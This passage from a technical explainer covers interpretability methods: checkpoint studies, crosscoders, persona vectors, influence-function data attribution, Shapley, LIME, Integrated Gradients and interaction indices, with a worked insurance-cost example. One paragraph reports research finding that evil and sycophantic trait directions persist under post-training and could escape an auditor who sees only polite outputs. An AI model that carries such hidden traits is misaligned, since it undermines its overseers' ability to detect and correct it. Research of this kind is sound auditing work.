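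*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied more complex abilities by testing checkpoints of OLMo 2 on prompts of labeled examples. At the earliest checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens for the 1B model, the models could already copy a label that had been repeated. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the 1B model learned to withhold a label when none had been repeated, while the 7B model mostly did so by 42 billion. Retrieving the label for the right class came last. The 7B model could do this by 630 billion tokens, but the 1B model never learned to.

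The spacing of checkpoints limits what such studies can find. If induction heads form within the first 5 billion tokens, checkpoints that start at 21 billion can't show how copying developed. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which several open models acquire skills, using checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. That spacing is fine for slower changes but would miss the formation of induction heads. Developers should save checkpoints more often at the start, because missing ones can't be recovered without rerunning the training.

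### Following learned features through training

Test scores show when an ability appears but not what changed inside the model. Comparing learned features is difficult because sparse autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce two unrelated lists. A crosscoder instead learns one list for several checkpoints at once. Each feature has its own output direction at each checkpoint, and the lengths of these directions show how strongly each checkpoint represents it. For two checkpoints, with directions d₁ and d₂, researchers compute

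‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is new at the later checkpoint, a value near 0 means it has disappeared, and 0.5 means both checkpoints represent it equally.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pretraining checkpoints and found that detectors of particular tokens gave way to more abstract grammatical features, even after accuracy had stopped improving. A loss curve or test score would show little of this change. But crosscoders are approximations, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which also tracks features across training stages, warns against treating their features as ground truth.

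Other researchers follow a single direction across checkpoints. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Olmo 3 that represent traits such as being evil or sycophantic. To find the evil direction at each checkpoint, they had the model write as an evil character and as a harmless one, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted the harmless average from the evil one. Adding this direction to the residual stream made the model's answers more evil.

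Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 12 billion tokens, and still worked on the finished chat model. Their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0. DPO suppressed the evil and sycophantic traits more than any other stage of post-training.

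This is good evidence that post-training weakened traits that pretraining had created but did not erase them, so an auditor who saw only the finished model's polite answers could miss them. The traits didn't all develop at once, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The directions could also have formed before the method could detect them, because it works only once a model can write coherent text. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it.

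### Estimating the effect of a training example

The most direct way to find out what an example contributed is to remove it and train the model again. This is far too expensive to repeat for every document, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function:

f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here z is the example, n is the number of training examples, θ̂ is the trained parameters, and f is the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a particular answer. ∇L is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇f is the gradient of f. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An example has a large influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that affects f and in which the average loss curves little.

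For the simple model fitted to 2, 4 and 9, the formula underestimates the effect of removing 9. The loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)², and the prediction f is θ. The average loss is lowest at θ = 5, where H and ∇f are both 1. For z = 9, the gradient of the loss is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula gives a change in the prediction of −4/3, or about −1.33. The true change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

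The estimate is too small because the formula doesn't account for the extra weight each remaining number gets when 9 is removed. For a mean, the true change is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate. This factor is 1.5 for three numbers but only 1.003 for 300, so this source of error is negligible for one document among billions.

The formula has more serious problems with deep networks. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries. The formula also assumes that the loss is at a minimum, but training usually stops before then. H may also have no inverse, even in the a × b model, because moving along the line of equally good solutions doesn't change the loss. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of H. At a = b = 2.24, a constant of 0.1 gives an estimate of −1.32 for removing 9, while a constant of 1 gives −1.21, so the estimate also depends on this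 choice. For large models, methods such as EK-FAC also replace H with smaller matrices for each layer.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers test attribution methods by removing random sets of training examples, retraining the model, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) did this for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. EK-FAC and TRAK, another popular method, did no better than random guessing.

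MAGIC works backward through every step of the actual training run, instead of using the Hessian formula, to compute exactly how a small change in each example's weight would affect the result. Explaining each output takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training. If that ratio held for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, explaining one answer would cost roughly $8–14 million. MAGIC's predictions of how removing data would change the result also got worse as the share removed rose to 20%, and the method needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data don't have erratic effects. The language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, so they don't show that MAGIC can be used for pretraining.

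MAGIC fixes the seed and the order of the data, so it predicts how one particular model would have turned out. Most earlier methods predict the average over possible reruns, which makes this comparison somewhat unfair to them. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two. An author who wants to know how their book affected a company's model needs a prediction for that model, while a developer deciding whether to leave a source out of the next model needs the average.

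Another kind of test checks whether a method can find the documents that taught the model a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document stated each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents, but with 50 documents per fact it found less than 10%. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Simple word matching did well throughout, though the distinctive invented names made the matching easier.

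Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the usual loss. Its gradient for each token includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the key word with 99% probability, the factor is only 0.01, so less relevant words outweigh the key word in the gradient. Removing this factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods.

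The changes also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. After Yu and colleagues removed the documents that standard EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 30%. With both changes to EK-FAC, it fell by 46%. Changing only the loss in TRAK increased the drop from 8% to 40%. These are large improvements, but the model could evidently still learn many of the facts from the remaining documents.

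An influence estimate that works well for one kind of change to the training data may be misleading for another. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole mix of data. It describes an experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues on toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but perplexity, a standard measure of the model's prediction error, got 21% worse. Penalizing particular tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering data. Anyone who publishes an attribution should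 therefore say which change it refers to and whether retraining confirmed it.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) ran such a check in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, and their result is easy to overstate. They used the strength of an induction head as f and found that the most influential text was highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. They then retrained four small models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. In-context learning changed along with the heads, which is stronger evidence of a causal link between the two than the timing that Olsson and colleagues observed.

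The induction heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential examples. They also grew noticeably when training ignored a random 95% of the data. XML and LaTeX documents affected when the heads formed, but it would be wrong to report that the model has induction heads because of them.

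## Ranking the most relevant input features

An attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributed to a model's output. Sorting the features by score gives a ranking, such as a lender's list of the main reasons for refusing a loan. Most attribution methods only run the model on altered inputs, so people can use them without knowing how the model works inside or how it learned. But the same prediction can have several correct rankings, depending on choices that the ranking doesn't show.

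### Choices that come before any method

A local attribution explains one prediction, while a global attribution describes how much a model relies on a feature across a population. In the insurer's model, a high BMI adds 2 to a non-smoker's predicted cost and 22 to a smoker's, so no single score for BMI describes its effect on both groups.

Whoever ranks the features also has to choose which output to explain. Many classifiers compute log-odds and then convert them to a probability. A feature that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability from 50% to 88% if the log-odds start at 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if they start at 4. The feature looks equally important in both cases when measured in log-odds, but nearly irrelevant in the second case when measured in probability.

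A contribution is always a difference from something, so an attribution needs a baseline, which can be one reference input or a set of them. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so a method has to "remove" a feature by replacing its value with another, such as zero, the value of a randomly chosen customer, or a value typical of customers who are similar in other ways.

### Permutation importance

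Permutation importance is a global method. It shuffles one feature's column in the data, so that each customer gets some other customer's value, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance of feature j = L(data with column j shuffled) − L(original data)

L is the model's average error, here the squared error. If the insurer shuffles the smoking column, 32% of customers get the wrong smoking status (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The prediction changes by 10 for the half of them with a BMI under 30 and by 30 for the other half. Because the model predicts each group's average cost, the squared error rises by

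0.32 × (0.5 × 10² + 0.5 × 30²) = 160

Shuffling the BMI column gives half of the customers the wrong value, which changes the prediction by 2 for non-smokers and 22 for smokers:

0.5 × (0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 22²) = 50

Smoking therefore ranks first. A feature the model doesn't use has an importance of zero, because shuffling it can't change any prediction. The scores don't add up to a meaningful total. Shuffling both smoking and BMI raises the error by 178, less than the sum of their separate scores, 210, because each score includes the error from disrupting their joint effect.

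### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among members whose contributions depend on who else is present. For a model, the features are the members and the prediction takes the place of the earnings. Let v(T) be the prediction when the features in the set T have the customer's values and all others come from the baseline. If the model has d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

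φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)], summed over all sets T without i

|T| is the number of features in T. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to T. The first is the probability that exactly the features in T come before i when all the features arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds, over every possible order.

Two features can be ordered in only two ways, each with probability one half. The table shows how the values are calculated for a smoker with a BMI of 30 or more, first compared with a non-smoker with a BMI under 30 and then with the average over all customers.

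| Step | Against a non-smoker, BMI under 30 | Against the population average |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither feature) | 5 | 10 |
| v(smoking only) | 15 | 26 |
| v(high BMI only) | 7 | 13 |
| v(both) | 37 | 37 |
| Smoking arrives first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 26 − 10 = 16 |
| Smoking arrives second | 37 − 7 = 30 | 37 − 13 = 24 |
| **Value for smoking** | **20** | **20** |
| High BMI arrives first | 7 − 5 = 2 | 13 − 10 = 3 |
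| High BMI arrives second | 37 − 15 = 22 | 37 − 26 = 11 |
| **Value for high BMI** | **12** | **7** |
| Total | 32 | 27 |

In the last column, 26 is the average prediction if everyone smoked, since half would have a low BMI and a predicted cost of 15, and half would have a high BMI and a predicted cost of 37. The average would be 13 if everyone had a high BMI (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 37).

Smoking gets 20 both times by coincidence, but the value for BMI falls from 12 to 7. Other baselines can change the ranking itself. If the baseline is a smoker with a BMI under 30, smoking gets 0 and BMI gets 22. If it is a non-smoker with a high BMI, smoking gets 30 and BMI gets 0. These are all correct Shapley values for the same customer and the same prediction of 37, so anyone who publishes a ranking has to disclose the baseline with it.

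The right baseline depends on the question. The population average suits a customer who wants to know why they pay more than most people. A smoker who wants to know how quitting would change the prediction needs a baseline that differs only in smoking, which gives 30. Even that figure only describes the insurer's formula and doesn't predict how quitting would affect their medical bills.

Shapley proved that this rule is the only one with all four of the following properties. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Features that always add the same amount get equal values. A feature that never adds anything gets zero. If two models' outputs are added together, each feature's values are added too. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the popular SHAP methods and emphasized a further property called consistency.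 If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's value can't fall.

These proofs determine how to divide the credit once someone has chosen v, but not which v to choose. They also don't guarantee that the division is informative. When the comparison is with the non-smoker with a low BMI, the rule gives each feature half of the 20 that depends on both, and the two scores alone don't show that there was a joint effect.

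People often turn local values into a global ranking by averaging their sizes and ignoring their signs. Against the population average, the insurer's four kinds of customer have these values:

| Customer | Smoking status | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, BMI under 30 | −3 | −2 |
| Non-smoker, BMI 30 or more | −5 | 2 |
| Smoker, BMI under 30 | 12 | −7 |
| Smoker, BMI 30 or more | 20 | 7 |

The average size, weighted by each group's share of customers, is 6.4 for smoking and 3.0 for BMI. Smoking looks about twice as important as BMI by this measure and about three times as important by permutation importance.

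Computing exact Shapley values requires v for every set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets, so developers usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders or sets. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP method uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how LIME fits its linear model around one text or image:

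1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies with random parts switched off, and run the original model f on each copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Choose a small number of parts, and fit a linear model g to them by minimizing Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]². Its coefficients are the attributions.

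σ can affect the scores a great deal. If switching a feature off sets it to 0, a smoker with a high BMI has only four possible copies. When D² is the number of features switched off and each copy is used once, σ = 1 gives smoking a score of 24.6 and BMI a score of 16.6. As σ grows, the scores fall toward 20 and 12, and as it shrinks, they rise toward 30 and 22.

LIME also doesn't guarantee that the linear model matches the original, even for the customer it is explaining. With σ = 1, it predicts 35.6 for this customer instead of 37. Lundberg and Lee showed that a different weight makes the same kind of regression return exact Shapley values:

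weight = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

Here k is the number of features left on, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the linear model to match the original in both cases. This version, KernelSHAP, sets the weights by a rule instead of an arbitrary choice of σ, but it still needs a baseline.

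LIME can also give different explanations on different runs, because it normally uses randomly altered copies of the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. The linear model may also fit poorly, however many copies LIME uses. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. They also point out that the chosen parts of the input can't explain some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, switching patches off can't reveal that the tint is responsible.

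LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on new messages. One explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the important words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers that would be useless elsewhere. An approximate explanation was enough to reveal the problem because these words had no plausible connection to religion.

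### Integrated Gradients

For a neural network, the gradient shows how much the output changes with a tiny change in each input feature. The gradient alone is a poor measure of a feature's contribution, because the output can level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so it would attribute none of that rise to x, the model's only feature.

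Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

To apply this to the insurer's formula, let S and B take any value from 0 to 1. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both equal α. The gradient for smoking is 10 + 20α, which averages 20, and the gradient for BMI is 2 + 20α, which averages 12. These match the Shapley values for the same baseline, but the two methods don't always agree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

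The method shares some of the Shapley value's guarantees: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and a feature that can't affect the output gets zero. It is also implementation-invariant, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. Two older methods that pass credit backward through a network, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack this property, according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

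"Every possible input" includes inputs that never occur. Suppose the insurer replaced 20SB with 20S²B. No customer's prediction would change, because S is always 0 or 1. The Shapley values would stay at 20 and 12, but Integrated Gradients would give 23.3 and 8.7, because it also uses the model's output for values of S between 0 and 1. This matters less for continuous features, such as pixel brightness, though the line may still pass through images unlike any in the training data.

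The baseline must be chosen as carefully here as with Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. But the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel, so the pixels of a black cat would always receive zero attribution. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend a blurred or average image instead.

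The methods often disagree because each answers a slightly different question. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A theorem also shows that no method can have every property people might want. Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline and a way of removing features. The insurer's figures support this, since BMI's score went from 12 to 7 without any change to the model.

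### Correlated features

The insurer's two features are independent, which avoids a difficult problem. Suppose the form also asked about waist size, and that the customers with a large waist were exactly those with a high BMI. Let W be 1 for a large waist and 0 otherwise. The insurer's formula doesn't use W.

Marginal replacement fills in missing features with values from randomly chosen customers, regardless of the features already known. For the smoker with a high BMI, smoking and BMI keep their earlier values of 20 and 7, and waist size gets 0.

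Conditional replacement uses only customers who match the known features. Knowing that someone has a large waist now reveals that they have a high BMI, so v(waist only) is 13, the same as v(high BMI only). Averaging over the six possible orders gives 21.3 for smoking, 2.8 for BMI and 2.8 for waist size. Waist size gets as much credit as BMI, although the model never uses it.

Marginal replacement also has a drawback, because it runs the model on people with a high BMI and a small waist, who don't exist in these data. Suppose the model contained an extra term, 100B(1 − W). The term is zero for every real customer, so no test on real customers would detect it. But under marginal replacement, BMI's value would rise from 7 to 32 and waist size's value would become −25, while the conditional values would stay the same.

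Permutation importance has the same weakness, because shuffling a column breaks its link with the others and can produce unrealistic cases. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) made this criticism. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three alternatives that reduce or eliminate such cases.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on what the user wants to explain, because marginal replacement is true to the model and conditional replacement is true to the data. They tested each in a setting where they expected it to do better.

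In the first setting, lending, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether applicants would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, in order, to the average. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more. That is a good reason to use it when telling applicants what to change, but the result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, and resetting the feature changes the log-odds by exactly that amount.

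In the second setting, biology, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped, which a researcher choosing genes for further tests would want. But they also found that an elastic net, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, improved the marginal ranking. Changing the model may therefore solve the problem without changing the attribution method.

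Conditional values can also show that a model relies on proxies for a feature its designers left out, such as race. For the same reason, they are risky evidence of what a model uses, because they could assign importance to race even if the model ignored it. Rudin saw this problem in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

Marginal replacement is the better default for explaining a decision to the person affected, since a customer shouldn't be told that their waist size raised their premium when the formula ignores it. It often helps to treat closely linked features as one. If the insurer grouped BMI and waist size, both kinds of replacement would give 20 for smoking and 7 for the group, even with the extra term in the model.

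### Different models, different rankings

Each method so far explains a single model, but equally accurate models can rely on different features. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes reporting the range of a feature's permutation importance across all models of one type that predict nearly as well as the best.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much feature rankings differ between types of model. The study trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests) and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, with three random seeds each. It kept only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same label, about 68% on average, and compared the models' Shapley values for each case. This produced 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models.

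| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two tree-based models | 0.68 |
| A tree-based model and logistic regression | 0.42 |

In 35% of all comparisons the correlation was below 0.5, and in 77% the two models differed on at least one of the top three features. On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict people's incomes, marital status, relationship and occupation ranked highest for XGBoost, while education, sex and age ranked highest for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from the two rankings.

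The insurer's models show how this can happen. In the linear version, 3 + 20S + 6B, smoking's value against the population average is 16 for every smoker. In the original formula, it is 20 for smokers with a high BMI and 12 for the others. One feature's effect can't depend on another feature in a linear model, but it can in a tree. Thackshanaramana also argues mathematically that when the true pattern includes this dependence, more data won't close the gap.

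The study probably overstates how similar the models were. The tree-based models averaged 82–83% accuracy, and logistic regression averaged 79%. Agreement on a label is also weak evidence that models are similar, because one might put the probability at 51% and the other at 99%. Two models that gave the same output for every input would have identical Shapley values, provided the baseline and the method of removing features were the same. The disagreements are therefore between models that compute different things but give the same yes-or-no answer.

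Part of the gap may also come from how it was measured. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, which can replace missing features differently. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap between the two rows of the table shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

A second experiment trained models on identical data. Two XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37. Thackshanaramana treats this as the central result, but the perfect agreement is weak evidence. XGBoost makes no random choices with default settings, so the two seeds probably produced the same model. The study acknowledges that neural networks fit the theory less well. Pairs of them had an average correlation of 0.55, not much above the 0.51 between neural networks and trees.

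The practical advice is still to compare several good models before presenting one ranking as the explanation. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of models for the case in question. When four models had an average above 0.7, the fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same datasets used to test them, so they may work less well on others.

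### What a reported ranking should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. The insurer could complete it as follows for a smoker with a high BMI, whose attributions are 20 for smoking and 7 for BMI.

| Item | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Four-term formula, version 1.0; one customer's predicted yearly cost, in thousands of dollars |
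| Features and display | Smoking, and BMI of 30 or more; signed values, not rescaled |
| Baseline | All current customers, with an average prediction of 10 |
| Replacement of missing features | Marginal, from the same customers |
| Path or sampling | Every set of features; no sampling |
| Guaranteed properties | The four Shapley properties, and consistency |
| Approximation error | None; the calculation is exact |
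| Sanity check | The values change when random numbers replace the model's parameters |
| Faithfulness and stability | Setting smoking to 0 lowers the prediction by 30, and setting high BMI to 0 lowers it by 22, which is the same order; at a BMI of 29.9 the values would be 12 and −7 |
| Known weaknesses | The values don't show the joint effect; correlation isn't a concern, because the two features are independent |

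The stability entry is the most useful for a reviewer. When BMI changes by 0.1, it goes from raising the prediction to lowering it, which is another reason to question the cut-off at 30.

The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard, and it has no item on whether another good model would rank the features differently. The insurer should add one. The insurer's linear model gives this customer 16 for smoking and 3 for BMI, so smoking still ranks above BMI, though the amounts are different.

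Auditors need the whole table, but customers need only the result and the baseline: "Your predicted cost is $27,000 above our average customer's. We attribute $20,000 of that to smoking and $7,000 to your BMI."

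## Measuring how input features interact

Two input features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. In the insurer's model, smoking raises a person's predicted cost by 10 if their BMI is under 30, and by 30 if it is higher. The difference between these two effects, 20, is the size of the interaction.

A model with no interaction between two features is additive in them, meaning that it is the sum of one function that ignores the first feature and another that ignores the second (Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, 2008). An interaction is any part of the model that such a sum cannot reproduce.

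To measure it, take the effect of feature i when feature j is present, v(i, j) − v(j), and subtract its effect when j is absent, v(i) − v(neither). This gives the second-order difference:

v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(neither)

For a smoker with a high BMI, compared with a non-smoker with a BMI under 30, the interaction is 37 − 15 − 7 + 5 = 20. Starting from BMI gives the same answer, because a high BMI adds 22 for smokers and 2 for non-smokers, a difference of 20.

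Like an attribution, the result depends on the baseline. Against the population average, the result for the same customer is 37 − 26 − 13 + 10 = 8. In general, the insurer's formula gives 20 × (S − 0.2) × (B − 0.5), where 0.2 and 0.5 are the averages of S and B. A smoker with a BMI under 30 therefore gets −8, although the formula's coefficient is +20. The minus sign means only that this combination costs less than you would expect from the two average effects.

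Interactions also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose that smokers with a high BMI cost 21 instead of 37. Smoking would then triple the cost at either BMI, from 5 to 15 or from 7 to 21. A model of the logarithm of cost would have no interaction, but in dollars the second-order difference would be 21 − 15 − 7 + 5 = 4. Anyone who reports an interaction should therefore name the scale as well as the baseline.

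### What a single score hides

The Shapley values for a smoker with a high BMI, compared with the non-smoker with a BMI under 30, are 20 for smoking and 12 for BMI, and each includes half of the interaction. A model with no interaction, 5 + 20S + 12B, would give this customer the same prediction and the same two scores, so you can't tell from the scores which model produced them. But if the customer's BMI fell below 30, the additive model's prediction would fall by 12 and the insurer's by 22.

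Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to the equal split for a different reason. They follow the interaction as the features move in small steps from the baseline to the new values, and give more credit to the feature whose steps contribute more. As the steps get smaller, the result approaches Integrated Gradients. On a German credit dataset, their method changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. The method could help someone who needs one score per feature, but any division hides that the effect was joint. Reporting the interaction as a separate number is simpler.

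### Functional ANOVA and the H-statistic

The second-order difference describes one customer. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) describes the whole model by splitting it into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and an interaction:

f(S, B) = f₀ + f_S(S) + f_B(B) + f_SB(S, B)

The constant, f₀, is the average prediction, 10. To find a feature's main effect, we set the feature to one value for every customer, average the predictions, and subtract f₀. For smokers, this gives 26 − 10 = 16. Statisticians call the average before subtraction the model's partial dependence on the feature. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the constant and both main effects.

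| Customer | Constant | Smoking | BMI | Interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, BMI under 30 | 10 | −4 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Non-smoker, BMI 30 or more | 10 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 7 |
| Smoker, BMI under 30 | 10 | 16 | −3 | −8 | 15 |
| Smoker, BMI 30 or more | 10 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 37 |

Each part's contribution to the variance of the predictions is its average square, weighted by the customers' shares. This is 0.8 × 4² + 0.2 × 16² = 64 for smoking, 9 for BMI, and 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16 for the interaction. These add up to the total variance, 89, because the two features are independent. When features are correlated, the parts can overlap.

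Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic is based on the interaction's share of this variance:

H² = Σ [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk²

F_jk is the partial dependence on both features together, and F_j and F_k are the partial dependences on each alone. Each is shifted so that its average is zero. The sums are over all customers in the data. For smoking and BMI, H² is 16/89, or 0.18. Related formulas test whether a feature interacts with any other feature in the model, and whether three features have a joint effect beyond those of their pairs.

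H² can make a trivial interaction look important. Suppose the insurer's model also contained the term 0.1XY, where X and Y are irrelevant facts about a customer, each coded as 1 or −1 with equal probability. The term changes a prediction by only $100. But X and Y have no main effects, so all of their joint variance, 0.01, comes from the interaction, and their H² is 1. A list sorted by H² would put this pair above smoking and BMI.

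Friedman and Popescu knew that the statistic could be large for an interaction with little influence, and suggested dividing by the variance of the whole model instead. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) show how much the denominator matters. They trained XGBoost models on data from twelve functions with known interactions and ranked the feature pairs. The top 15 by H² contained 48% of the true pairs on average, compared with 88% when they ranked by the numerator alone. In a sample of these runs, 88% of the false pairs in the H² list joined two features that had no effect on the answer.

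The numerator is therefore better for ranking and easier to interpret. For smoking and BMI, its average is 16, whose square root is 4, so the interaction typically changes a prediction by about $4,000.

### Interaction scores for one prediction

When a model has more than two features, the second-order difference for a pair can depend on which other features are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets T of the other features:

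I(i, j) = Σ [|T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] × [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)]

SHAP interaction values arrange these numbers in a grid. Half of each pair's index goes in row i and half in row j, and the rest of each feature's Shapley value goes on the diagonal. For the smoker with a high BMI, compared with the population average, the grid is:

| | Smoking | BMI | Shapley value |
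|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoking** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **BMI** | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Software can compute this grid exactly for models made of trees.

Several other indices exist, and all of them give the same result for the insurer's model. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg explain why in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022). If a model has only single-feature and pairwise terms, the indices recover those terms, provided that missing features are replaced with values drawn from their marginal distribution. The indices differ when a model has interactions among three or more features but the explanation stops at pairs, because each index has its own rule for allocating the higher-order effects.

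Suppose a model adds 60 to a customer's cost only if they have all four risk factors. The table shows the scores for a customer with all four, compared with someone who has none. The last four columns give the total score of the features and pairs that a customer with one, two, three or four factors would have. The correct totals are 0, 0, 0 and 60.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | One factor | Two | Three | Four |
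|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 | 105 | 180 |
| k-SII | −15 | 20 | −15 | −10 | 15 | 60 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | −12 | 18 | −12 | −6 | 18 | 60 |

The Shapley interaction index counts the same effect several times, so in one example its scores add up to 180 instead of 60. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) criticizes the index for this and reports cases where it seemed to give an interaction the wrong sign.

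The index k-SII corrects the total by subtracting half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair, while leaving the pair scores unchanged (*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, 2025). Here each feature gets 15 − (20 + 20 + 20)/2 = −15, although no risk factor ever lowers the cost.

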